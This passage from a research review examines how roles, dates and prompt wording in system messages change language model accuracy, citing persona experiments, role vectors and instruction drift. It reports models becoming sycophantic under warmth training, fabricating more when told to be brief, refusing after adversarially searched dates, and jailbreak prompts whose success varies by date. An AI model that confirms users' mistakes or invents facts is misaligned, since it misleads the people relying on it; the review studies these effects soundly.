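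The date can also directly distort a comparison of roles. Granite and Mistral keep it in a default system message, which disappears when a developer supplies their own. So when a researcher compares "no role" with "You are a helpful assistant" on these models, adding the role also removes the date and the rest of the default message. Zahran and colleagues found 16 recent conference papers that ran models whose templates insert the current date. None of the papers stated the date, although 13 named the type of graphics processor.

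Churn is a particular problem for studies of attacks because they usually begin with questions the model answered correctly, so every switch counts as a loss and no gain can offset it. Zahran and colleagues saw the same effect with 786 jailbreak prompts kept because they worked against Llama-3.2-3B on one date. All 786 worked again when rerun on that date, but 15% to 32% failed on each of nine other dates in 2024–2026. Only 2.5% failed on all eight of the randomly chosen dates, so many of the stored successes were evidently borderline cases.

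### Dates chosen to do harm

Zahran and colleagues also searched for the worst dates among about 3.7 million strings in date format, from the year 0000 to 9999, including impossible dates such as 31 February. They looked for dates that changed the model's output as much as possible on 32 questions. They then chose a date in two ways, taking either the one that lowered accuracy most on another 32 questions or the one that changed the output most, without looking at accuracy. They did not use the 96 test questions for either choice.

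The table gives the largest loss for each of the four affected combinations and the largest loss in any other model. The z values are calculated from the counts.

| Model and benchmark | Date | Points lost | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 17 January 3846 | 36.5 | 36 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1 May 1342 | 28.1 | 29 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | 28 September 1963 | 20.8 | 24 | 4 | 3.8 |
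| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 25 February 1941 | 18.8 | 19 | 1 | 4.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B, IFEval | 31 December 2016 | 15.6 | 23 | 8 | 2.7 |

The gpt-oss result would be convincing as a single test, but it is one of 24. If the tests are independent and none of the 24 dates had an effect, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Zahran and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing the threshold by 24, which requires a z of about 3.1. Only Llama results passed this stricter threshold. Most of the loss in gpt-oss came from answers that never finished.

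The Llama models mostly failed by refusing to answer. Their template gives December 2023 as the knowledge cutoff, with the date directly below it. One response said that "the knowledge cutoff date is December 2023, and the current year is 3846". Llama-3.1-8B lost 36 MMLU questions with that date, and an automatic check for typical phrases classified 33 of them as refusals. In Llama-3.2-3B, changing the stated cutoff to 1900 removed the MMLU loss and cut the IFEval loss from 20.8 points to 5.2.

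An odd year alone does not necessarily lower the score, however. Given the date 14 July 3846, Llama-3.1-8B scored one point higher on MMLU than it did with an ordinary date. The damage comes from particular strings that random sampling would almost never find. A loss of 36.5 points therefore measures what a search can achieve, not the risk from ordinary dates. No date within 2024–2026 that Zahran and colleagues scored caused a statistically significant loss.

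### How much scoring can explain

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording that studies report in language models comes from rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer as wrong because it has an unexpected form. For instance, a program that compares words gives "Fifty years" only half marks if the reference answer is "50 years".

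They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded templates for each question and greedy decoding. They scored the results in two ways, by fixed rules and with another language model as a judge. For multiple-choice questions, the fixed rules selected the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, without having it write an answer. For other questions, they counted shared words or extracted the answer from the text. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, assessed whether each written answer matched the reference.

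The scoring method sometimes made a large difference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was half a point with the judge model. On MATH, where the rules accepted equivalent formulas, the two methods gave similarly stable results, so a program can grade answers well if its rules are good enough.

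This is strong evidence about average accuracy, but an average can stay the same while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also had three people grade 3,600 answers, covering 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answers were correct under some templates and wrong under others. That share was 48% on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

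Hua and colleagues reasonably read these figures as a sign of stability, but the figures can also be used to estimate churn. A question answered inconsistently across the 12 templates must differ in at least 11 of the 66 template pairs, so churn between two templates averages at least 4.5%. The agreement score they report for the same answers (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81) implies that churn is at most about 9%. The date study's 6.6% lies within that range. The two papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Average accuracy is fairly stable under harmless changes, while a noticeable minority of individual answers switch, even when people do the grading.

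Rigid scoring could well explain some of the stranger results in the ChatGPT study, such as the large variation in word-overlap scores with no role, or the failures on yes/no questions in every character attack. It can't explain the algebra mistake that depended on the date, because the model's reasoning and chosen option both changed. It accounts for a small part of the losses with searched dates. On IFEval, Llama-3.2-3B's responses sometimes began with a complaint about the date and then completed the task properly, but the complaint contained commas, which the instructions had forbidden. Ignoring these complaints reduces one loss from 18.8 points to 12.5.

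Scoring can also hide a failure. When Zahran and colleagues scored Llama-3.2-3B only by which MMLU option it gave the highest probability, the loss on 25 February 1941 shrank from 18.8 points to 5.2. The model still had most of the knowledge, but a user would have received a refusal.

### Controls for a sound experiment

A study of roles or character edits needs at least these controls:

- Reruns of the unedited version, as many as the edited version gets, with the date and software fixed. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, compared a detailed professional system prompt with "You are a helpful assistant" three times on the same 280 questions. The differences were +1.8, 0.0 and +0.4 points, and a study with a single run could have reported any of them.
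- A paired test on the same questions, with the numbers of gains and losses published so that others can check it.
- A correction for the number of comparisons. Eight roles on ten benchmarks make 80 comparisons with the empty prompt, of which about four would pass the 5% threshold by luck. Kassis used Holm's method, a less strict relative of Bonferroni's, and wrote down the planned comparisons before the main runs, which prevents a researcher from picking the most flattering ones afterwards.
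- Separate questions for choosing an edit and for testing it. The same goes for roles. If 20 role instructions are equally good and churn is 6.6%, the best scorer on 100 questions will look about three points better than it really is.
- A check that the right answer is still right. Hou and colleagues had three graduate students examine 120 of their successful rewrites, and 117 had kept the original meaning and answer. They had also considered GPT-4o-mini as an automatic checker, but about 9% of the failures it approved were not valid.

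## Experiments that vary the role and measure accuracy

Prompting guides often advise developers to tell a model that it is an expert. In the 2023 ChatGPT study, replacing a plain assistant role with a suitable profession changed most scores by less than a point, but the study covered only one model and a handful of roles. Three later experiments went much further by using open models, which researchers can download and run on their own computers.

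Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on multiple-choice questions in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*; the published 2024 version covers nine models. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) defined how a role should affect a model's answers, then measured how often nine models behaved that way. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested factual knowledge, writing and safety in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, and found that a role can improve results in one of these areas while worsening them in another.

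| | Zheng and colleagues | Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine, with 3 to 72 billion parameters | Nine, with 2 to 72 billion | Five with 7 or 8 billion, and the larger Mixtral |
| Questions | 2,410 from MMLU | 21,575 in 27 tasks | All 14,042 in MMLU, 80 open-ended tasks, several hundred harmful requests |
| Roles | 162 occupations and relationships | Experts, names, favourite colours, education levels | 12, each in three lengths |
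| Baseline | No system message | No role | The model's default system message |
| Form of a multiple-choice answer | The model writes an option's number | The model writes a response and a program extracts the answer | The option letter with the highest probability counts as the answer |

### Expert roles and average accuracy

Zheng and colleagues tried 162 roles, of which 112 are occupations (including AI roles such as "chatbot") and 50 are relationships such as "mother" or "boss". Each role appeared in four sentences. Two gave the role to the model, for example "You are a lawyer", and two gave it to the user. Accuracy was slightly higher when the user had the role.

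Across the models, no role significantly improved accuracy over having no role, and some lowered it. None of the 162 roles measurably changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-72B. More roles lowered accuracy in Llama-3-70B than in the smaller models, but there was no overall trend with model size. Results for individual roles, such as the lower accuracy with "ecologist" in Mistral, are weak evidence of harm, because with 162 roles and the usual 5% threshold, about four will look harmful in any one model by chance.

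The experiment is good evidence against a large benefit from any of these roles, but it could have missed a small one. The statistical model accounted for differences between language models but not between questions, so it was less precise than a paired test. For example, if a model gets 70% right, two unpaired runs of 2,410 questions have to differ by about 2.6 points to be significant at the 5% level. Combining several models helps, but a real gain of about one point could still go undetected.

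Accuracy was detectably higher, by 0.4 percentage points, when the role matched the subject (a lawyer for legal questions, for example) than when it came from another field. That is a difference of about ten questions out of 2,410. This comparison doesn't show whether a matching role gives better accuracy than no role.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found somewhat more support for expert roles. Their first requirement is that a model should do at least as well with an expert role as with no role. They did not require an improvement, since a good model should perform at its best without being told that it is an expert. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, 78% to 100% of the tasks met this requirement. Llama-3.1-70B with moderately specialised experts did best, improving significantly on 37% of the tasks and getting significantly worse on none. Gemma-2-27B with very specialised experts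 did worst, getting worse on 22% of the tasks and improving on half as many.

The experiments used two kinds of expert role. The first was a fixed sentence for each task, such as "You are an expert in biology". It produced no significant gain when averaged over all models and tasks. For the second kind, another model, Gemma-2-27B, wrote three roles to fit each question, from broad to very narrow. The two narrower levels produced significant gains.

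A narrow role can contain a hint. For a question about a cart in a collision, the examples given to Gemma include "You are an expert in elastic collisions", which identifies the part of physics to use. Another example describes an expert who applies information from a passage even if it contradicts prior knowledge. In that task, the passage deliberately contradicts the facts and the right answer follows the passage, so the role effectively explains how to answer correctly. A 3-billion-parameter model that answers after a 27-billion-parameter model has read and classified the question is getting help, and any gain in accuracy may have little to do with the word "expert". A fair control would give the same hint without the role, such as "This question is about elastic collisions".

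### Choosing the best role for each question

Zheng and colleagues also picked the role that worked best for each question. This raised accuracy significantly for all four models they tested this way, and they treat the result as the upper limit of what roles could achieve. It does not necessarily mean that every question has an ideal role that developers only need to find.

The gain would appear even if the roles' effects were random. If 162 people guess blindly among four options, the probability that all of them get a given question wrong is 0.75¹⁶², which is practically zero. Picking the best guesser for each question therefore gives a score of 100%, even though none of them knows anything. The score is that high only because the selection uses the answer key.

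Real models answer most questions the same way whatever the role, so their gain is smaller. Suppose a model always gets 65% of the questions right and 25% wrong. On the other 10%, any small change to the prompt makes it right half the time. Every role then scores about 70%, but picking the best role for each question gives 75%, because the model gets nearly all of the unstable questions right at least once in 162 tries. Even if it gets a question right only 1% of the time, it has an 80% chance of answering correctly at least once.

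A program should be able to learn which role suits which question if roles help for a reason, but not if their effects are random. Zheng and colleagues tried several ways of choosing a role: using the one worded most like the question, the best one in the training data, the best one for the question's field, or the one chosen by a classifier trained to predict suitable roles. Most did only slightly better than picking a role at random, and for Qwen they did worse.

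The classifier's failure to raise accuracy is a better test than its F1 score of 0.77 for Qwen2.5-72B, which seems to suggest that it can identify suitable roles. F1 combines the share of the classifier's picks that are right with the share of suitable roles it finds. If a suitable role means any role under which the model answers correctly, most roles are suitable for most questions. When 70% of all combinations of role and question are correct, a program that approves every role already gets an F1 of 0.82. The failure to raise accuracy supports the view of Zheng and colleagues that the effect of a role on a single question is largely random, much like the changes in answers after a date is changed. An experiment would settle this by taking the best of 162 harmless sentences that contain no role and checking whether the gain is just as large.

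### Names, colours and education

Developers often give a chatbot a name, which is irrelevant to tasks such as arithmetic. The second requirement in *Principled Personas* is that such irrelevant details should not affect performance. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested twelve names, including Alexander and Yumi, and six favourite colours.

In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 points. The share of tasks with significant effects ranged from 14% (Qwen2.5-3B with colours) to 59% (Llama-3.1-8B with names and Llama-3.1-70B with colours).

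For each task, these figures describe the worst of the twelve names or the worst of the six colours, so some harm would appear by chance. If names had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one of twelve would look significantly harmful is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%. (The tests share a baseline, so they are not fully independent.) For six colours the chance is about 14%, which equals the lowest figure in the results, so colours may not affect Qwen2.5-3B at all. But chance can't explain a figure of 59%, or a loss of 30 points on tasks that each have at least 200 questions.

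A program extracted the answers by looking for fixed patterns, so it could miss correct answers in an unexpected form. Part of a large fall in accuracy under those names could therefore reflect the format of the answers rather than what the models knew. On 3% to 14% of the tasks, depending on the model, accuracy was significantly higher with every one of the names or colours than with no role. Any opening sentence probably changed how the model approached the task or laid out its answer, since twelve different names are unlikely to all make a model better at the same task.

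The third requirement is that relevant details of a role should affect performance in the expected direction. A person with a graduate degree should do better than one with primary schooling, and an expert in the right field should do better than an expert in the wrong one. Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored this by comparing the expected and observed orders of the roles using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the orders agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

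The largest Llama and Gemma models usually did better when the role had a higher education level, while the level mostly made no difference to the Qwen models. On average, each step up in education added 0.7 points, each step in specialisation added 0.8, and each step towards the right field added 0.2. The last figure is close to the 0.4 points that Zheng and colleagues found for matching roles, which is reassuring because the tests were so different.

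This third requirement is reasonable for a novelist who wants a believable character, but awkward for a developer who wants correct answers, because a model that gives worse answers when told that it is uneducated passes the test. The requirement measures, in large part, how readily a model lowers the quality of its answers to fit a role.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried three remedies for the sensitivity to irrelevant details:

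- an added instruction that details unrelated to the task should not affect the quality of the answer
- two steps, in which the model first answers with no role and then revises its answer in the role
- both together.

The remedies reduced the harm from names and colours and kept the benefit of expert roles in the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but made things worse for the smaller models. A developer with a small model is therefore better off deleting the irrelevant details than instructing the model to ignore them. The two-step remedies also weakened the effect of education and expertise, probably because the model stayed close to its first answer.

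### Better style, worse recall

Hu and colleagues suggest that the results are mixed because a role, being an instruction, strengthens the behaviors a model learns late in training but interferes with its recall of facts learned earlier. A model learns facts in the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to continue ordinary text. In a later stage, it learns to follow instructions, adopt a tone, keep to a format and refuse harmful requests.

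Each of the 12 roles came in three lengths: about five tokens ("You are a mathematician"), about 75, and about 150. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest expert roles and to 66.3% with the longest. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the drop with the shortest roles is a net loss of about 500 correct answers, far too many to be due to chance.

The first five tokens lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, and the next 145 lowered it by only 1.7 more. If the drop came from the amount of text before the question, it should have grown much more with length. The longer roles also differ in content. The long mathematician role includes instructions to double-check every operation and watch for sign errors, so comparing long roles with short ones mixes the effect of length with that of the extra instructions.

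To test writing and conversation, Hu and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks in eight categories. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers from 1 to 10. Long expert roles raised the score by 0.65 in extracting information from text, 0.60 in science and 0.40 in reasoning, and also raised it in writing and roleplay. They lowered it by 0.65 in coding, 0.20 in the humanities and 0.10 in mathematics.

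Each category has only ten tasks with two turns each, so a change of 0.65 amounts to 13 points over 20 graded answers, and a few badly failed answers could produce it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the coding score under an expert role is 6.75 ± 1.0, so the loss in coding is smaller than the margin of uncertainty. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain in science to a more structured layout that the grading model scores higher, not to better science. In *Principled Personas*, which uses exam questions with fixed answers, expert roles tended to lower accuracy or make no difference in physics and engineering.

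The best evidence for their account comes from a safety test. A role called "Safety Monitor" raised the model's refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a collection of jailbreak prompts, from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more refusals out of 79. The five-token version, "You are a safety monitor", produced half the gain. Both results fit the idea that refusing is a trained behaviour that a role can strengthen. But all the requests were harmful, so a model that had become more likely to refuse any request would have scored just as well.

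Expert roles lowered Mistral-7B's scores in all eight MT-Bench categories, including from 8.98 to 6.25 in extraction, while its MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. These results are the strongest evidence against the view that roles help with tone and format. That view predicts almost the reverse pattern for this model, with higher scores in writing, roleplay and extraction.

The two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had learned to reason at length by imitating that larger model. Unlike the other models, they scored higher in reasoning, coding and science with every role, even roles unrelated to the subject. Hu and colleagues conclude that the extra text helped and its content hardly mattered. They could have tested this directly by replacing the role with an unrelated sentence of the same length.

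Hu and colleagues conjecture that a role may switch the model into a mode that favors following instructions over recall. But they measured only outputs, which can't distinguish this mechanism from other explanations. Testing the conjecture requires measurements inside the model.

### Using a role only where it helps

If roles help with some requests and hurt with others, the obvious remedy is to use them selectively. Hu and colleagues built a system called PRISM that does this without a written role. It prepares a model in five steps:

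1. For each of the 12 roles, the model writes questions that would suit it.
2. The model answers each question twice, with the role and without.
3. The model compares the two answers, then compares them again in the opposite order. The answer with the role wins only if the model prefers it both times.
4. A small program, the gate, learns to predict from a question whether the role would win.
5. An adapter, which is a small set of extra weights, learns to produce the winning answers without the role in the prompt.

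When a user asks something, the gate decides whether to switch the adapter on. If it stays off, the original model answers.

The third step exists because an earlier version, in which the model scored each answer out of 10, went wrong. Mistral gave higher scores to its answers as a mathematician in 68 of 100 cases, although the outside grader's mathematics score fell from 9.05 to 6.10 with the same role. The model had given higher scores to longer answers with more steps, even when they were wrong. A developer who tries a role, reads a few answers and likes the thorough style could easily make the same mistake.

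With PRISM, Qwen2.5-7B kept its MMLU score of 71.7%, and its average on MT-Bench rose from 7.56 to 7.76. When the adapter was always on, MMLU accuracy fell to 67.4%, so the gate is essential for preserving factual accuracy. It does this mainly by leaving the adapter off, which leaves the original model unchanged. The gate switched the adapter on for only about 6% of MMLU questions. A developer could get most of the same protection by leaving the role out of the prompt for factual questions.

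The benefits elsewhere were uneven. Writing the safety role into the prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's average refusal rate from 52.9% to 62.0%, while PRISM left it at 52.9%. For the two distilled reasoning models, the gate left the adapter off for 97.6% and 99.4% of the questions, and little changed. Qwen's overall improvement of 1.7 points is an average over 15 categories, eight of them from MT-Bench with ten tasks each. Those 80 tasks therefore count for twice as much as MMLU's 14,042 questions.

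### Why the studies disagree

Different tasks and models explain part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues stress both, and they found that MMLU losses were larger in models whose training had put more weight on system prompts. But all three experiments included Qwen2.5-7B. Zheng and colleagues found that none of 162 roles measurably affected its accuracy on MMLU questions, whereas in Hu and colleagues' detailed results, its MMLU accuracy fell from 71.7% to 69.0% with matching roles and to 66.9% on average across all 12 roles.

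The length of the roles can't explain this, because even the five-token roles in the second experiment reduced accuracy, and they look just like the roles in the first. Placement can't explain it either, because both experiments put the role in the system message. Placement also made little difference for Qwen, although Llama's accuracy fell less when the role was in the system message than when it was in the user message.

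The two experiments obtained answers differently. Zheng and colleagues had the model write the number of an option. Hu and colleagues showed the model five solved examples, then compared the probabilities of the letters A to D as its next token, without having it write anything. If a role makes the model more likely to begin with "As a mathematician, I would", the probabilities of the four letters describe a reply that the model was not going to give. Hua and colleagues found that accuracy measured this way can vary widely with the wording of a prompt even when the accuracy of written answers hardly changes.

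Llama-3.1-8B's results give a stronger reason to suspect the measurement. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 68.4% to 46.3% with expert roles, and in the social sciences it fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. A model that had only lost access to its knowledge would guess and score about 25%. Hu and colleagues had no social scientist among their roles, so they used their "helpful assistant" role for that group, as they did for MMLU's remaining miscellaneous subjects, where accuracy fell only from 74.2% to 68.0%. If the same role text lowers accuracy by 55 points in one group of subjects and 6 in another, that looks more like a fault in the measurement than a loss of knowledge. Rerunning the test with written answers would show how much of the effect on MMLU is real.

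Studies also differ in what they count as "no role". Hu and colleagues report that the template for Qwen2.5 contains a default message telling the model it is Qwen, a helpful assistant, and they kept this message in their baseline. Zheng and colleagues sent no system message, so if their software applied the standard template, their baseline for Qwen also contained a role. For Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the default system message with an empty one lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.4% to 64.0%. This change involved no role, yet it reduced accuracy more than expert roles did in Qwen.

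*PerMix-RLVR* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to take on roles without losing accuracy, points out that most experiments with roles combine them with further detailed directions. The long roles of Hu and colleagues and the narrow experts of Luz de Araujo and colleagues both include such directions. In the 2023 ChatGPT study, adding one sentence about what to do had far more effect than changing the identity, so the added directions could easily cause gains and losses that a paper attributes to the role.

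Prompt format can still matter far more than any of these roles in recent models. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply legal rules, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 five classification tasks in a standard format with solved examples. GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67%, while two Claude models scored above 87% on every task. On one task, GPT-5.4 answered yes 98.7% of the time in this format but 45.5% of the time with a simpler prompt. The correct answer was yes in about half the cases. Someone who tested a role only in the first format might credit the role with a large improvement that a change of format alone would also have produced.

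### Instructions to be warm, brief or cautious

A system prompt can also set a manner, such as warmth, without naming an identity. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) studied warmth, mainly by further training models on friendlier versions of real chatbot replies. This training raised the rate of wrong answers by an average of 7.4 percentage points across four sets of questions, on trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Training on cold, terse replies did not have this effect, so further training alone was not the cause.

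Ibrahim and colleagues then put the same warmth instructions in the system prompt of three unmodified models. Accuracy fell again, but by less, and not for every model and task. The largest losses, 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B, occurred when the user also stated a wrong belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it is probably London. The instructions could plausibly cause such errors, since correcting the user can seem less warm than agreeing.

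The results of Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest which tasks role experiments should include. Four of the five models they trained to be warm did about as well as before on MMLU and GSM8K, but across all five the error rate on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose by 8.6 percentage points. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open which features of a task cause the loss. When users stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the originals. The role experiments by the Zheng, Luz de Araujo and Hu groups measured accuracy on benchmark questions in which no user states a belief. A chatbot given a friendly role could do well on such questions and still be more likely to confirm a user's mistake.

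Instructions to be brief seem to reduce accuracy for a different reason. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests in English, French and Spanish from the AI testing company Giskard, includes system prompts that ask for short answers. Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* compares a neutral instruction with one that asks for concision and describes the effect on invented facts as dramatic. The news site The Decoder reported that resistance to inventing facts fell by as much as 20% in some models, with clear drops in Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini. The proposed explanation is that correcting a false premise takes more words than going along with it. If a user asks why a battle that never happened was lost, the model can name a reason in five words, but it needs a sentence or two to explain that there was no battle.

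This matters to developers because they often ask for short answers to save money or time, without considering accuracy. The models measured date from early 2025 or earlier. In a follow-up that December, Giskard (2025) found that the newest flagship models were no better at avoiding fabrication than models a year and a half older. That result concerns fabrication in general and does not establish whether asking for short answers still makes it worse.

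The three role experiments don't measure the effect of telling a model to abstain when it is unsure. Their accuracy questions all have a correct answer, and the scoring gives no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the roles that Hu and colleagues used tells the model to indicate when it is uncertain, but the scoring uses only the probabilities of four letters, so it can't show whether the model did. The 2023 study did test permission to return "None", but only on ChatGPT, where it helped only slightly with unanswerable questions.

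None of the three role experiments included a frontier model. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters and the newest date from early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how an expert role affects a current commercial model. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) varied the role given to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 100 responses to each puzzle in each condition, enough to separate an effect from random variation. But it told the models to answer as a human participant would. A model that obeys might make more of the mistakes that people make, so a developer could not use even a clear effect on accuracy to decide whether to write "You are an expert".

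## What a role instruction changes inside the model and how long it lasts

Hu and colleagues conjecture that a role makes a model favour instructions over recall. Researchers can test this by recording an open model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In these recordings, a role instruction changes the activations slightly but consistently. In tests over longer conversations, its effect on behaviour usually fades.

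### From activations to a role vector

A language model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, called its embedding, and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list using information from the tokens before it, and the result is the token's activation at that layer. The activation for "bank" depends on whether the earlier text was about rivers or loans. A role in the system prompt can affect activations in the same way.

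The topic and wording of a question affect activations far more than a role does, so researchers isolate the role by subtraction. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, had models answer the same questions with a role prompt and with the default prompt. For role r and question i, the difference is

d(r, i) = h(r, i) − h(default, i)

where h is the activation at a chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer. They then averaged these differences, giving questions from the role's own field as much total weight as questions from other fields:

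v(r) = ½ × (average d, own field) + ½ × (average d, other fields)

The result, v(r), is the role vector. A grading model scored how clearly each answer expressed the role, from 0 to 3. Answers that scored below 2 did not count, and those that scored 3 counted one and a half times as much as those that scored 2.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. On a question about contracts, the default activation is (10, 2) and the activation with a lawyer role is (11, 4). On a question about cooking, they are (3, 9) and (5, 10). The lawyer role changes the activations by (1, 2) and (2, 1), which are similar even though the different topics put the activations themselves far apart. With equal scores, the average of these changes, (1.5, 1.5), is the lawyer vector. If the cashier vector is (2, 0), the two roles are 45° apart.

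Researchers usually report the cosine of this angle, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0.71 at 45° and 0 at a right angle. Random vectors with thousands of numbers instead of two nearly always have a cosine close to 0.

### Six occupations in two small models

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues applied this method to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The six roles were a mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer, a professor of corporate law, a general professor, an administrative assistant, an athlete and a cashier. The lawyer and the law professor share most of their knowledge, so comparing them tests whether a role vector contains more than subject knowledge. Each model answered 90 questions in each role, 15 of them from that role's field, and the researchers repeated the extraction 30 times.

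| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between repeated vectors for one role | 0.90–0.98 | 0.91–0.97 |
| The same, without the part that all six roles share | 0.84–0.97 | 0.77–0.91 |
| Angle between lawyer and law professor | 49–53° | 37° |
| Angle between general professor and law professor | 54–58° | 42° |

The cosines are for temperatures above 0, where answers vary between runs, and the angles are for a temperature of 1. At that temperature, vectors computed repeatedly for the same role are typically 12° to 24° apart on Qwen and 17° to 25° apart on Llama, so the lawyer and the law professor are clearly distinct on Qwen and somewhat less so on Llama. On both models, each of the 30 vectors was closer to its own role's average than to any other role's.

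The six vectors share a part that makes up 36% to 76% of a vector's squared length on Qwen and 65% to 84% on Llama. This shared part could have made repeated vectors look similar whatever the occupation, but the second row of the table shows that they still agree well without it.

The vectors are also small. Activations with and without a role have a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99, and the difference between them is about a tenth as long as a typical activation. The occupation may not account for all of that difference, because the role prompts also described how each professional thinks and works and, on Qwen, replaced the default system message.

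### A trace that single answers barely show

A model told to answer as a lawyer may give much the same advice on boiling an egg as one told to answer as a cashier. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues asked a grading model which of six roles a Qwen answer sounded like. It identified the prompted role in 94% of answers to questions from the role's own field, but in only 26% of answers to other questions. With no role in the prompt, the figure for those other questions was 6%, below the 17% expected from guessing, probably because the grader matched the topic of the answer to an occupation.

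The activations identified the role much more reliably. A vector built only from questions outside the role's field always matched the right role on Qwen and failed only for the cashier on Llama. So the role changes the activations consistently, even on questions where the answer barely reveals it.

The comparison favours the activations, however, because each vector combines up to 75 answers while the grader saw one at a time. A grader who read all 75 might also have recognised the lawyer. The activations also come from the tokens of the answers, so part of the trace reflects differences in wording. About a quarter of Llama's answers named the role, as in "As a corporate M&A lawyer". Without those answers, each remaining vector still matched its own role, but the other answers would still differ in subtler ways of style. A stricter test would give the model identical text to read with and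 without the role.

### Adding the vector instead of the role prompt

A vector can match the right role without affecting the model's behaviour. To test for an effect, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues removed the role prompt and added the vector to the activations while the model wrote its answer. They counted an answer as a success if it was coherent and fully in role. The table shows the success rates on Qwen at a temperature of 1, some of which are derived from the published differences.

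| What the model received | All 540 answers | Own field (90) | Other fields (450) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 9.3% | 18.9% | 7.3% |
| Role vector | 32.0% | 55.6% | 27.3% |
| Role prompt | 34.6% | 80.0% | 25.6% |
| Both | 42.4% | 80.0% | 34.9% |

Adding the vector raised the success rate by 22.8 points, while a random vector of the same size had no clear effect, so the vector's direction matters. But the vector never reliably beat the role prompt, which was far better on questions from the role's own field. On Llama, the largest gain was 7.0 points, about 20 points short of the role prompt, and it appeared only with greedy decoding.

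One reason a vector falls short of a prompt may be that the model keeps using the prompt as it writes. A mechanism called attention sets how much information the model takes from each earlier token when it computes the next one. In *As X, Do Y* (2026), a study of how roles and tasks combine, researchers deleted the role text and inserted a stored activation in its place. They measured how far the model's predictions for the next ten tokens were from those with the full role text, on a scale where 0 means identical. Inserting the activation reduced the gap only from 3.05 to 2.84. Even the exact activation recorded with the role text present reduced it only to 2.64.

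None of this shows that a role makes answers more accurate. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues scored how well the answers expressed the role, and an answer can sound like a lawyer's but get the law wrong. They cite one experiment that did measure correctness, in which Wang and colleagues (2025) built vectors for two roles, including a mathematics teacher, from selected features of the activations. These vectors mostly outperformed the role prompt on arithmetic and commonsense questions.

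Hu and colleagues' conjecture therefore remains open. The part that all six vectors share might be the general shift they had in mind, but adding it alone raised role expression on Qwen by only 4.4 points. Adding it while the model answers factual questions would test the conjecture directly.

### The default assistant as one role among many

A model with no role instruction still has a character, the helpful assistant it learned to play in training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, located this character among 275 others in three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. When they looked for the direction along which the vectors representing these characters varied most, the three models gave nearly the same result. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, with the default assistant close to them, and bards and ghosts were towards the other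 end.

This may help explain why expert roles change accuracy so little. Roles such as lawyer or researcher are already close to the default, and Lu and colleagues found that models usually take on such roles while still identifying as an AI. For example, when Qwen 3 32B was told that it was a debugger and asked for its name, it answered "My name is Qwen".

Lu and colleagues also tracked the default character through conversations of up to 15 turns with no system prompt. It stayed close to its starting point when the simulated user wanted help with code or writing, but moved well away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply. The drift therefore seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on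 the length of the conversation.

Much longer sessions may be different even when the work is technical. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models at points along a coding session of 1,242 turns. Drift from the assistant's usual manner was common but varied greatly between models, with average losses ranging from 0.83 points to slightly below zero on a scale from 0 to 3.

### How long instructions hold

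In most chatbots the system prompt stays in the input throughout a conversation, but its instructions can still lose influence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured this loss with 100 system prompts whose effects a program could check, such as "Always reply in French". They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, and at each round they replaced one message with a test question. LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds and began to follow its partner's. The version of GPT-3.5 they tested drifted less but still lost about 10%.

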